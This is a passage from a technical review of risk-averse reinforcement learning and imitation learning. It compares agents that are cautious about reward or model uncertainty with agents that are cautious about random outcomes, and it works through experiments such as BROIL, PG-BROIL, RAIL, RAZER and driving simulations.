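For example, suppose v is 10, 8, 2 or 0 under four equally likely reward functions, and q is 50%. At σ = 2, the only shortfall is 2, with probability one quarter, so the mean shortfall is 0.5 and the expression equals 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. This is the maximum over σ, and it equals the mean of the two worst values, 2 and 0.

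Brown and colleagues can therefore find the policy with a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Its unknowns are the counts u(s, a), the threshold σ, and a shortfall for each sampled reward function. Each shortfall must be at least σ − v and at least zero. For the counts to be consistent with the environment, the visits to each state must equal its starting probability plus the discounted visits that lead to it. Dividing u(s, a) by the total count for state s gives the probability of taking action a there.

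The program took about two minutes on a laptop for a gridworld with 3,600 states. Brown and colleagues cite a time of two hours on a similar-sized grid for a method that knows the reward and applies CVaR to random outcomes. The implementations differ, but there is also a mathematical reason for a gap. The counts alone determine the expected return but not the spread of returns, as the delivery robot example shows.

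### When to repair a machine

The first test of BROIL used a prior over costs and no demonstrations. A factory machine ages through four states, and in each state the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. The cost of replacing parts is normally distributed. The cost of doing nothing has a low mean but a long tail, which gets longer as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions from this prior and applied CVaR to the worst 1%. Later offline experiments use a ten-state version of the machine.

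The risk-neutral policy never replaces any parts, because doing nothing costs less on average. As λ falls, the agent starts replacing parts some of the time. At λ = 0, it replaces them with some probability in states 2 and 3 and always in state 4. Brown and colleagues report large improvements in the worst 1% of cases for a small loss of average return. The agents have the same environment and sampled rewards and differ only in λ, so epistemic aversion causes the change in behaviour.

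The experiment did not include an aleatoric-averse agent. As in Lavaland, the formula implies that such an agent would treat the long tail as the risk-neutral agent does, since neglect has a fixed penalty under each sampled reward function. Only the random starting state and any randomness in how the machine ages could make it act differently.

The repairs made only some of the time in states 2 and 3 are also informative, because epistemic aversion can lead an agent to randomize. If repair costs 10 under one hypothesis and nothing under the other, and neglect costs the reverse, either action has a worst-case cost of 10. Tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected cost of 5 under both hypotheses, so an epistemic-averse agent prefers the coin toss to either action.

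An agent that applies CVaR to outcomes gains nothing from tossing a coin, because the toss adds randomness and a cost of 10 is still possible. Under CVaR, a random mixture of policies provably never scores higher than the best policy in the mixture, whether the agent is aleatoric-averse or jointly averse. Only the epistemic-averse agent therefore has a reason to randomise as a hedge. In the machine problem, the costs of repair and neglect are both uncertain, which is probably why the most cautious policy mixes repair and neglect.

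### Why a cautious agent may cross unfamiliar ground

The second test used a small gridworld with red and white cells, both of unknown reward, and an exit in the bottom right corner. One demonstration suggested that white was better than red and that reaching the exit was good. The demonstrator never visited the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and applied CVaR to the worst 5%.

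The risk-neutral agent takes a short cut through the red cells. The most cautious agent also takes a short cut, through the red cell on the far right. When Brown and colleagues instead measure each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's, which they call baseline regret, the most cautious agent avoids red completely. At higher values of λ, the agent using baseline regret also takes the short cut.

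Suppose the short cut crosses one red and two white cells, while the detour crosses five white cells. The robot thinks it equally likely that the penalty per cell is 1 for white and 8 for red, or 4 for white and 5 for red. The demonstrator also crossed five white cells.

| Route and measure | White 1, red 8 | White 4, red 5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut, total return | −10 | −13 | −13 |
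| Detour, total return | −5 | −20 | −20 |
| Short cut, relative to demonstrator | −5 | +7 | −5 |
| Detour, relative to demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If total reward matters, the worst case is a heavy penalty on white cells, which makes a long walk over them the bigger risk, so the robot crosses red. If only the comparison with the demonstrator matters, a heavy penalty on white cells affects both equally and cancels out. The remaining risk is that red is much worse than white, so the robot takes the detour. Brown and colleagues give the same explanation for their grid, where the cautious agent must guard against reward functions that penalize white heavily and red only slightly more.

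So an agent averse to epistemic uncertainty does not always avoid unfamiliar ground. It avoids plans whose total reward would be bad under a plausible hypothesis, and a detour over familiar ground can have a worse total than a short cut over new ground. The agent that Bajgar and colleagues built avoided its unfamiliar tile because it knew the reward of every other tile almost exactly, whereas the agent in the red-and-white grid was also unsure about the terrain it had seen. As with the reference points in Lavaland, changing the baseline can reverse the plan even when the posterior and the strength of the aversion stay the same.

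This matters for anyone who tests epistemic aversion by counting visits to novel cells. A test that measured total return instead could find little difference here between the risk-neutral agent and the most cautious one. An aleatoric-averse agent would also cross red, because movement on this grid is deterministic.

Brown and colleagues also ran two older imitation methods. LPAL plans against the worst possible reward without considering how likely that reward is. It always avoided red, but it did not always leave the grid quickly because it is also designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is risk-neutral, sometimes took the short cut and sometimes moved away from the exit. Both versions of BROIL had better returns across the posterior, but this result is limited because BROIL optimises over the same posterior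 and the experiment specified no true reward.

### Epistemic caution in continuous control

The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known transition function. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, improves a policy by trial and error:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
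2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward function, and average the scores to estimate v for each one.
3. Find the threshold σ that separates the worst stated fraction of reward functions from the rest.
4. Adjust the policy to improve its return, giving the reward functions at or below σ extra weight.

With CVaR at the worst 5% and λ = 0.5, a reward function in the tail has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 / 0.05 = 10.5, while the others have 0.5. The agent therefore concentrates on the reward functions under which it is currently doing badly. It averages over trajectories before it compares reward functions, so it is still averse only to epistemic uncertainty.

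Javed and colleagues first gave the agent a prior over rewards, without demonstrations. In their version of CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward is b times the cart's position, and the agent considers seven values of b from −1 to 0.2. One unit to the left of centre, the reward is +0.4 on average and −0.2 in the worst case. At the centre, the reward is 0 for every b, so the robust choice is to stay there. Agents trained with a lower λ had better worst-case returns but lower average returns.

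In a navigation task, a robot steers towards a goal with grey regions in the way. It gives these possible effects on its reward:

| Effect of the grey region | −500 | −40 | 0 | +40 | +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The average is +5, so the risk-neutral agent drives straight through the grey regions. At λ = 0.45 the robot partly avoids them, and at low values it takes a longer path that avoids them almost entirely. However, complete caution (λ = 0) was not the best setting even for a cautious user, because it did worse than λ = 0.2 on both average return and the worst 4%. This is apparently because training becomes unstable when only the tail counts.

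In the third task, a robot arm with two joints had to reach a target near a red circle. Entering the circle brought a bonus of 2 with 80% probability, a penalty of 2 with 10% probability, and otherwise nothing. As λ fell, the arm entered the circle in fewer episodes.

In PG-BROIL, these probabilities represent beliefs about one fixed reward. If the reward were instead drawn anew from them in every episode, an agent averse to epistemic uncertainty would value the circle at +1.4 and enter it, while an agent sufficiently averse to aleatoric uncertainty would stay out. Javed and colleagues ran only the fixed-reward version, so this contrast is a prediction from the formulas.

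An imitator can also apply epistemic caution without inferring a reward. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos et al., 2020) trains an ensemble of models on expert driving, each of which estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a given path. Its method, robust imitative planning, scores each path by its lowest rating from any model, then chooses the path with the highest score. In unfamiliar scenes, where the models tend to disagree, this guards against a path that a single model rates highly by mistake, and Filos et al. report fewer overconfident errors. The caution is epistemic because the method takes the worst case over models. However, a comparison with a single-model driver cannot isolate the effect of that caution, because such a driver lacks both the ensemble and the worst-case rule.

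### Imitators that guard against bad luck

Another family of methods builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which two neural networks train against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, while the agent's policy learns to make that difficult. The discriminator's output serves as a learned cost, whose average the agent minimises.

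Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) noticed that agents trained this way had more very bad episodes than the expert. Their method, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), adds a penalty for the CVaR of the learned cost over the worst 10% of the agent's own trajectories. RAIL has no posterior over rewards and uses one cost function at each training step. The penalty applies to the spread of outcomes under that function, so the added caution is toward aleatoric uncertainty.

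Santara and colleagues compared RAIL with GAIL on five simulated robots and evaluated both using a hidden true reward. The table gives the average return in the worst 10% of episodes, with the signs reversed because the original figures are costs.

| Robot | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.34 | −13.25 | −9.41 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
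| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL did better in the worst 10% of episodes on every robot, but Santara and colleagues evaluated each agent on only 50 episodes, so each of these figures is based on about five episodes.

It is also unclear which random outcomes RAIL was guarding against. In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) point out that these simulated robots are deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the agent's own choice of actions. They used the same implementation of GAIL and did not find the poor tail performance that Santara and colleagues had reported. On such tasks, aversion to random outcomes can make the agent's behaviour more consistent, but the environment has no random hazards for it to avoid.

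Lacotte and colleagues therefore added noise to CartPole. A push in one direction has a 20% chance of being applied with between zero and eight times the intended force. They compared GAIL, RAIL and their own method, risk-sensitive GAIL, which tries to make the agent's worst outcomes at least as good as the expert's worst outcomes. RAIL compares the agent's worst outcomes with the expert's average outcome, so it ignores how much risk the expert took.

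They also proved that matching the expert's average behaviour isn't enough. If the agent's visits to states and actions differ from the expert's by a small distance δ, the gap between their worst 30% of costs can still be at least δ / 0.3, which is more than three times δ. For the worst 10%, the gap can be at least ten times δ.

On noisy CartPole, the average return was 296 for GAIL, 315 for RAIL and 319 for risk-sensitive GAIL, against 333 for the expert. The differences were much greater in the worst 30% of episodes, where GAIL averaged 109, RAIL 163, risk-sensitive GAIL 208 and the expert 294. Here aversion to random outcomes improved returns in the worst episodes without lowering the overall average.

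The result for RAIL was less stable. When Lacotte and colleagues counted only the ten best of each method's last 100 policies, the worst-30% figures were 258 for GAIL, 229 for RAIL and 278 for risk-sensitive GAIL. On a noisy pendulum, RAIL's tail was no better than GAIL's under the main measure, and its average cost was higher (1,150 against 907). Risk-sensitive GAIL had a somewhat better tail than both, but all three methods were far from the expert.

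These results are distributions of cost, so they don't show which actions the cautious agents changed, such as whether the CartPole agents pushed less often in the unreliable direction. An epistemic-averse agent that was confident about the reward and the dynamics would have no reason to push less often that way unless doing so improved its average return.

### Both kinds of caution on the same tasks

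Javed and colleagues ran PG-BROIL against RAIL on three tasks with demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should collect pieces of trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. It learns from three pairs of demonstrations, and a human preferred one demonstration in each pair. In the robot-arm task, the arm learns from five such preferences, and none of the demonstrations enters the red circle. The experimenters then moved the target, so that the circle sometimes lay in the arm's way.

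The comparison included four other methods. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions directly, and GAIL is RAIL without the tail penalty. Preference-based reinforcement learning plans for the single most likely reward function. Bayesian REX infers a posterior from the preferences and plans for the average reward. PG-BROIL also used a posterior from Bayesian REX, so comparing these two methods is a fairly direct test of epistemic aversion.

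| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey area | Arm: steps in red circle | Arm: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Preference-based | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

In the arm task, the preferences showed that the target was good but contained no information about the circle. The average reward for the circle was above zero, so Bayesian REX often entered it. PG-BROIL entered it much less and spent about as long at the target as Bayesian REX did. RAIL also had a low count in the circle, but this is not evidence of successful caution because it hardly ever reached the target.

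In TrashBot, epistemic aversion made the agent more active. The average reward function gave roughly equal weight to collecting trash and to being in the white area, so the Bayesian REX agent had little reason to collect trash. But many reward functions in the posterior gave the white area a negative weight, so an agent that also had to do well under those could not stay there and had to pick up trash.

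The third task was the Atari game Boxing, where the score is the number of hits landed minus the number received. The average reward strongly favoured hitting the opponent and did not account for the risk of being hit. PG-BROIL balanced the two and scored 23.9 on average, while no other method scored above 1.7.

Javed and colleagues attribute RAIL's poor result in TrashBot to its guarding against random outcomes rather than uncertainty about the reward. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. GAIL, the method RAIL builds on, has no tail penalty and also did badly, so much of RAIL's deficit comes from GAIL. RAIL also saw only the preferred demonstration in each pair, whereas PG-BROIL learned from both and from the preference between them. Finally, movement in TrashBot is deterministic, so there was little randomness for RAIL to guard against apart from the placement of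 new trash and the agent's own randomness.

It is fairer to compare each cautious method with the most similar method that lacks its form of caution. Adding aleatoric caution to GAIL halved the trash collected and reduced the steps in the grey area from 3.7 to 2.2, but changed almost nothing in the arm task. Moving from Bayesian REX to PG-BROIL, which adds epistemic caution, raised the trash collected from 1.6 to 8.4 and cut the steps in the red circle from 13.5 to 1.7. The two kinds of caution had different effects, but they were added to different learning methods, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of where the agents applied their risk measure.

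These results also need careful interpretation. Javed and colleagues report PG-BROIL's results in TrashBot and Boxing for the best value of λ they tried. In the arm task, each method had only three training runs, and the number of steps spent in the circle varied widely between episodes. An appendix gives a second set of TrashBot results, in which PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the grey area instead of the 0.1 in the first set. GAIL with 82 times as much training spent 0.35 steps there, but collected 3.3 pieces. PG-BROIL therefore seems to reliably collect more trash, but the evidence that it better avoids the grey area is weak.

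*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) combines aversion to epistemic uncertainty with aversion to aleatoric uncertainty. It adds a penalty to its imitation loss when a CVaR safety constraint fails, which can happen when the demonstrations came from different conditions. Its experiments compare standard imitation with the full method while both kinds of uncertainty are present, so they don't show the separate effect of either aversion.

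A closer comparison comes from outside imitation learning. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes agents that plan on a grid from a fixed dataset. The dataset has plenty of data on most cells but only k observations of a hazardous cell on the short route. One agent applies the risk measure CVaR to outcomes under its single best estimate of the crash probability. Another applies CVaR to a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions consistent with the data.

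While k is small, the agent with the single estimate takes the short, unsafe route. If the data contain no crashes, it estimates the crash probability as zero and has no spread in outcomes to penalise. The agent with the credal set avoids this route from the start. Once there are enough observations to estimate the crash probability precisely, both agents avoid the route because of its known risk.

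In the terms used here, the agent with the single estimate is averse only to aleatoric uncertainty, while the agent with the credal set is averse to both kinds. The experiment did not include an agent averse only to epistemic uncertainty. The formula implies that such an agent would avoid the hazard while k was small, then return to the short route once it knew the crash probability, if that route was still better on average.

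## Simulations built to separate noise from novelty

Most of the simulations that put noise and novelty in different places date from 2018 to 2021. They come from robotics, industrial control and driving, where the main unknown is how the environment responds rather than what the designer wants.

In *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023), Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues built a maze of this kind and a planner, RAZER, to cross it. The work first appeared under another title in conference proceedings dated 2022. RAZER avoids aleatoric uncertainty (noise) and seeks out epistemic uncertainty (novelty).

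### Two scores from one ensemble

RAZER plans with a learned model of its environment, an ensemble of neural networks (five of them in the maze). Given a state and an action, each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with a mean and a variance. The ensemble comes from an earlier planner called PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling", which serves as the risk-neutral baseline. Both planners choose an action as follows:

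1. Draw a batch of random action sequences. In the maze there are 128, each 30 steps long.
2. Simulate every sequence with many copies of the agent, called particles. At each step, a randomly chosen network moves each particle.
3. Score each sequence by the average cost of its particles.
4. Draw new sequences that resemble the best ones, and repeat a few times.
5. Carry out the first action of the winning sequence, then plan again from the new state.

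The particles scatter both because the networks predict noise and because the networks disagree. PETS averages over both sources of scatter, while RAZER scores each separately. Its aleatoric score is the variance the networks predict, averaged over the particles. Its epistemic score is the disagreement among the networks about the mean and the variance, measured along an extra simulated run that follows the predicted means.

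Suppose all five networks predict that a cube will move 2 units, each with a variance of 4. The aleatoric score is 4 and the epistemic score is 0. If the networks instead predict moves of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, each with a variance of 0.01, the aleatoric score is 0.01 and the epistemic score is 2.

RAZER then minimises

average cost + w_A · Σ √(aleatoric score) − w_E · Σ √(epistemic score) + safety penalty

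where the sums run over the steps of the plan, and w_A and w_E are weights that the user sets. The minus sign turns the epistemic term into a bonus, so the planner prefers actions whose results the networks disagree about.

For the safety penalty, the user marks a region of states as forbidden. At each step the planner fits a normal distribution to the particles, calculates the probability that the agent is in the forbidden region, and adds a large penalty if that probability exceeds a chosen limit. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both spread the particles, so this term penalizes both. The same planner can therefore penalize aleatoric uncertainty, reward epistemic uncertainty, and penalize both where a hard safety limit applies.

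Unlike the definition used so far, the aleatoric penalty applies to the spread of states rather than returns. A gust of wind that moves the cube by a metre therefore adds the same penalty on a wide platform as on a narrow bridge, although it is dangerous only on the bridge.

### Three bridges over lava

In the maze, called BridgeMaze, a cube starts on a platform on the left and has to reach one on the right. Three bridges cross the lava between them. The upper bridge is the longest route but also the safest, because it has walls. The lower bridge is shorter but has no walls, so a clumsy agent can fall off. The middle bridge is the shortest, but strong winds blow across it at random.

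The planners first had to gather their own data. PETS found the lower bridge and kept using it, so its model learned little about the rest of the maze. With the epistemic bonus, RAZER covered more and more of the maze, and a larger bonus made it explore further.

To test caution, Vlastelica and colleagues gave both planners the same model, trained on the broad data that RAZER had collected, and varied only the aleatoric penalty. This is close to a controlled comparison of a risk-neutral agent and an aleatoric-averse one.

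| Planner | Training data | Bridge | Success over 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | its own, narrow | lower, without walls | not reported |
| PETS | broad | sometimes the windy middle bridge | 58% |
| RAZER, best aleatoric penalty | broad | not reported | 96% |
| RAZER, very large penalty | broad | not reported; moves very slowly | lower again |

The gap between 58% and 96% is 19 runs out of 50, too many to be due to chance, although the 96% came from the best of several penalties. The paper doesn't report which bridge the penalised planner took. It presumably avoided the middle one, where the penalty is highest, but the success rate would be about the same on the lower and upper bridges.

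Risk aversion may not explain the whole gap between RAZER and PETS. Vlastelica and colleagues say that attempts on the windy bridge were very likely to fail, so a planner with accurate odds would probably have avoided it on average cost alone. PETS tried it because it detects a danger only if one of its simulated particles encounters it. RAZER reads the variance directly from the networks, so it doesn't depend on a particle encountering the danger. Part of its advantage may therefore come from correcting a poor estimate of average cost. A risk-neutral planner with many more particles, which the experiment did not include, might have done nearly as well.

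It also did not include an epistemic-averse agent, which could be made by changing the sign of the bonus. With the broad data, the networks should largely agree about all three bridges, so this agent would plan much as PETS did and sometimes try the windy one. With the narrow data, it would stay on the lower bridge and avoid the upper one because it had never crossed the upper bridge, even though that bridge is the safest of the three. The two cautious agents would therefore avoid different bridges, but this is a prediction from the formula.

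### Noise that starts at a threshold

Vlastelica and colleagues also added noise to standard robot simulations, but only in part of each state space. In Noisy-HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner's actions are randomly disturbed once its forward speed exceeds 6. Both planners, PETS and RAZER, learned their models from scratch, using about 45,000 steps of experience. PETS mostly neglected the noise, so its runner sped up, lost its balance and ended up slower than RAZER's. RAZER earned higher returns sooner. As in the maze, caution raised the average return, which again suggests that caution compensated for errors in the baseline's estimates.

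In a variant with a low ceiling, RAZER's safety penalty kept the runner's body below the limit most of the time. PETS often exceeded the limit, even though it faced the same cost for each violation. PETS counted the cost of simulated particles that hit the ceiling, while RAZER set a maximum probability of hitting it.

Noisy-FetchPickAndPlace gives the clearest evidence of a change in behaviour. A robot arm must move a box from one side of a table to the other. Over part of the table, noise can make the gripper drop the box. The shortest plan is to lift the box and carry it straight to the target. With the aleatoric penalty, the arm slides the box along the table through the noisy area and lifts it only where the grip is reliable. It dropped the box in fewer than 20 of 100 runs, even with considerable noise.

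The planner in this task used copies of the true simulator instead of learned networks, so it had no epistemic uncertainty. The change from lifting to sliding must therefore come from the aleatoric penalty. An agent averse only to epistemic uncertainty would have had nothing to penalise and would have lifted the box at once, as the risk-neutral agent did.

A four-legged robot that had to lean over a fragile object also planned with the true simulator. The safety penalty kept it off the object almost every time but made its movement towards its target slightly less accurate. The experiments on all these tasks included only the risk-neutral and aleatoric-averse agents, plus versions with the jointly averse safety limit.

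### Seeking the unknown and avoiding it

RAZER's epistemic bonus shows why separating the two scores is useful, but it is not evidence about epistemic aversion. An explorer that sought total unpredictability would keep returning to the windy bridge, because the wind stays unpredictable however often the agent crosses. The networks' disagreement about the bridge fades as data accumulate, so an explorer that seeks disagreement eventually moves on.

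Depeweg and colleagues measured this benefit in a simulation called wet-chicken. A canoeist earns more the closer he gets to a waterfall but must start again if he goes over it, and the turbulence varies across the river. They selected new data for the model using either epistemic uncertainty alone or total uncertainty. After 150 rounds, the model's score for predicting unseen data (log-likelihood, higher is better) was 1.18 with epistemic uncertainty and 0.57 with total uncertainty. On a simpler problem, where both measures were high in the same places, the scores were almost equal at −2.04 and −2.06.

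*A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2023) compared methods that respond to different kinds of uncertainty on two Atari games and a simulated highway. One method, SUNRISE, acts on epistemic uncertainty, another on aleatoric uncertainty, and a third on a weighted sum of the two. The paper's own method subtracts the variance of the return from its mean, using a distribution of returns that reflects both kinds. It earned the most reward on all three tasks, and SUNRISE did much worse on the highway.

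The methods are different learning algorithms, and in SUNRISE uncertainty is a reason to try an action, so this is not a comparison between kinds of caution. The highway result suggests that an agent should not pursue the unknown while ignoring noise, but it doesn't show how an agent that avoided the unknown would have driven.

*Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (Radic Webster and Flach, 2021) did reverse the sign. Its planner also builds on PETS, but subtracts a penalty from the return when the particles' predicted states vary widely. Each particle follows a single network for the whole simulated run, so a lasting difference between two networks spreads their particles apart.

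The researchers collected random experience of CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and deleted every example in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. The planner had to use a model trained on the remaining data, with no further learning. With the uncertainty penalty, the agent spent fewer steps in the deleted region, although nothing in its instructions forbade it. The agent also earned less reward, and the size of the penalty controlled the trade-off between avoiding the region and earning reward.

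The two agents shared a model and differed only in the penalty, so this is a fairly direct test of epistemic aversion against risk neutrality. Radic Webster and Flach acknowledge that their measure of spread doesn't fully exclude noise. But ordinary CartPole has no random disturbances, so most of the spread should reflect ignorance, and an aleatoric-averse agent would have had little reason to avoid the deleted region. The evidence comes from only three training runs, and Radic Webster and Flach measured success by time spent in unfamiliar states, not by any harm that occurred there.

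### Both kinds of caution on one model

The 2018 experiments by Depeweg and colleagues are the most complete comparison and one of the oldest. They included all four agents, using the separate weights described earlier. Their neural network receives an extra random input at every step, which represents unrecorded influences such as turbulence. Each sample of the network's weights is a hypothesis about how the system works, and the random inputs supply the chance events within that hypothesis.

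To evaluate a policy on their industrial task, they drew 50 sets of weights and simulated 25 runs of 100 steps with each. At every step, they averaged the cost over the 25 runs for each set. The variance of the 50 averages is the epistemic part, and the variance among the 25 runs, averaged over the 50 sets, is the aleatoric part. The policy then minimises

E[C] + Σ_t √( β² · Var_θ(E[c_t | θ]) + γ² · E_θ[Var(c_t | θ)] )

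Here C is the total cost, c_t is the cost at step t, θ is a set of network weights, β is the weight on epistemic risk and γ is the weight on aleatoric risk. Because both parts are under one square root, each weight has less effect when the other part is large. An epistemic variance of 1 with β = 1 adds 1 to the cost of a step that has no noise. If the step has an aleatoric variance of 9 and γ = 1, the same epistemic variance adds only √10 − √9, or about 0.16.

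The experiments used two simulators. The industrial benchmark imitates the control of a real plant, where the policy adjusts settings including velocity and gain. The system that collected the data was meant to keep both between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the model had little data from the rest of the range. In the second simulator, the task was to maximise a wind turbine's energy output, with only about 5,000 recorded transitions and heavy turbulence.

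Depeweg and colleagues judged each policy by its average cost in the true simulator and by its "model bias", the sum over all steps of the squared difference between the model's predicted average cost and the true average cost.

On the industrial benchmark, the risk-neutral policy's predicted and true costs diverged after about 20 steps, because the plan it had learned worked only in the model. With epistemic aversion alone (β = 4), predicted and true costs stayed close and the true cost was lower. With aleatoric aversion alone (γ = 4), the cost varied less from run to run, but the model bias was slightly higher than under epistemic aversion. Policies with no aleatoric aversion had the best trade-offs between cost and bias. Raising β further continued to reduce the bias but increased the average cost.

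Policies with a heavy aleatoric weight (γ = 7.5) gave the best trade-offs on the wind turbine. Depeweg and colleagues attribute this to turbulence, which strongly affects cost in the noisiest states, so a policy that avoids those states performs better.

Because the agents had the same learned model and differed only in the weights, their results are good evidence that the two kinds of caution lead to different policies and that the better choice depends on the environment. The measure of model bias also favoured epistemic aversion, because the expected bias equals the sum of the epistemic variances, as Depeweg and colleagues prove, and the β term penalises something close to that sum. This makes it more notable that aleatoric aversion did well on the turbine.

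The results appear as curves without printed values, and they show costs rather than the settings each policy chose. They also depend on a good approximation to the posterior. Depeweg and colleagues picked one that agreed with a slower reference method, and *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a common alternative can fit the data well and still split the uncertainty wrongly.

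### Unknown odds and unknown roads

An agent averse to both kinds of uncertainty has to account for how they combine. Rigter and colleagues studied this in 2021 with the betting game described earlier. In that game, an agent that planned with the average odds lost everything in its worst 3% of episodes.

The prior in that game shows why averaging is so harmful. The agent can stake 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units on each of six bets. Its prior over the probability of winning has a mean of 10/11, or about 91%, with most of the weight near 1 and some near 0. A single loss therefore cuts the expected probability of winning the next bet to 45% by Bayes' rule. An agent that plans with the fixed average still expects to win 91% of the time after a loss.

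We can use this to compare how likely each agent thinks it is to lose six bets in a row. With the average odds, the probability is (1/11)⁶, or about one in 1.8 million. With the full prior, each loss makes the next more likely, and the probability is

(1/11) × (12/22) × (23/33) × (34/44) × (45/55) × (56/66) ≈ 1.9%

An agent that cares about its worst 3% should take this seriously, but it is invisible in the average model.

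In Rigter and colleagues' second task, an agent drives a car to a destination over highways, main roads, streets and lanes. The typical travel time for each type of road is unknown, and the time for each section is also random. The agent loses a point for every unit of time and gains 80 on arrival. The researchers ran each agent for 2,000 episodes of each task, drawing the true odds or travel times from the prior for each episode.

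| Agent | Betting: worst 3% | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: average | Driving: worst 3% | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| Jointly averse, planning for worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Average model, planning for worst 3% | 0.0 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 20.7 | 26.1 | 30.1 |
| Jointly averse, planning for worst 20% | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
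| Average model, planning for worst 20% | 0.0 | 19.3 | 39.9 | 4.2 | 20.4 | 36.6 |

Each cautious agent is most fairly judged on the worst fraction of outcomes it planned for. In the betting game, the jointly averse agent and the average-model agent got very different results at 3% but nearly the same results at 20%. At 3%, the jointly averse agent protected its worst outcomes by hardly betting at all, which lowered its average winnings by almost 50 units. At 20%, it was ahead by 0.8 units, less than the standard error of either agent's result.

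In the driving task, joint aversion did better at both levels, with the larger lead at the worst 20%. At that level, the average-model agent scored 20.4 on the measure it was optimizing, no better than the risk-neutral agent's 21.5, and its average return was much lower.

The average-model agent resembles an aleatoric-averse agent, since it penalises only chance events within a single model, but the two can behave differently. Suppose the bet either always wins or always loses, and the agent doesn't know which. The aleatoric-averse agent finds no randomness under either hypothesis, so it bets as the risk-neutral agent would. The average-model agent treats its ignorance as noise and assumes that each bet has a small, independent chance of losing. This makes it cautious, but not cautious enough, because the bets actually all win or all lose together.

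The average-model agent may do worse partly because it never revises its estimate of the odds or travel times, while the risk-neutral and jointly averse agents both learn during the episode. Rigter and colleagues ran no agent averse only to epistemic uncertainty, so their results show the benefit of taking both kinds of uncertainty into account, but not how the two kinds differ.

### Hidden cars and speeding cars

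Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) tested each kind of uncertainty separately in a driving study, *Ensemble Quantile Networks*. They trained an agent to drive a simulated 12-metre truck across an intersection where objects block its view of the side roads. Each second, the agent chooses whether to stop, keep its speed or go. It cannot tell when a car will emerge, or whether an approaching car will turn off or drive straight on, and more training does not remove this aleatoric uncertainty.

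To make the truck cautious about random traffic, Hoel and colleagues used a network that learns the whole distribution of returns for each action, and had the truck choose the action whose worst outcomes had the highest average. They tested each version on 1,000 new episodes and repeated the training five times.

| Traffic | Truck plans for | Collisions | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | average | 10.8% | 15.8 s |
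| Sparse | worst 50% | 0.1% | 24.0 s |
| Dense | average | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Dense | worst 50% | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| Dense | worst 10% | 0.2% | 45.0 s |

In sparse traffic with no car in view, the risk-neutral truck drives through at full speed, while the aleatoric-averse truck slows down before the hidden area so that it can still stop if a car appears. Both trucks' learned distributions include the small chance of a crash, but only the aleatoric-averse truck gives it extra weight.

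The collision rates are higher than they would be in normal traffic because the experimenters programmed the other cars to ignore the truck. The rates also depend on the rewards. A successful crossing earns 10 points, a crash loses 10, and each second of delay reduces the reward for crossing by 5%. Arriving eight seconds later therefore reduces that reward by about a third, so a risk-neutral truck will accept a crash in one crossing out of ten to avoid the delay. A much larger penalty for crashing would probably have made it slow down too. Hoel and colleagues considered this option but point out that rewards of very different sizes can disrupt training.

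They also trained a new truck for each level of caution. The distribution of returns depends on how the truck will drive later, so a truck that learned this distribution under a risk-neutral policy and then switched to a cautious one would guard against risks it no longer faces. They criticise an earlier driving study for changing the level of caution after training.

An ensemble of ten trained networks, each with a fixed random network added to its output, is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Training cancels out the random part in familiar traffic but not in unfamiliar traffic, so the networks disagree when the traffic is unfamiliar. The truck follows the ensemble's average recommendation unless the disagreement passes a threshold, in which case it stops before the intersection if it still can.

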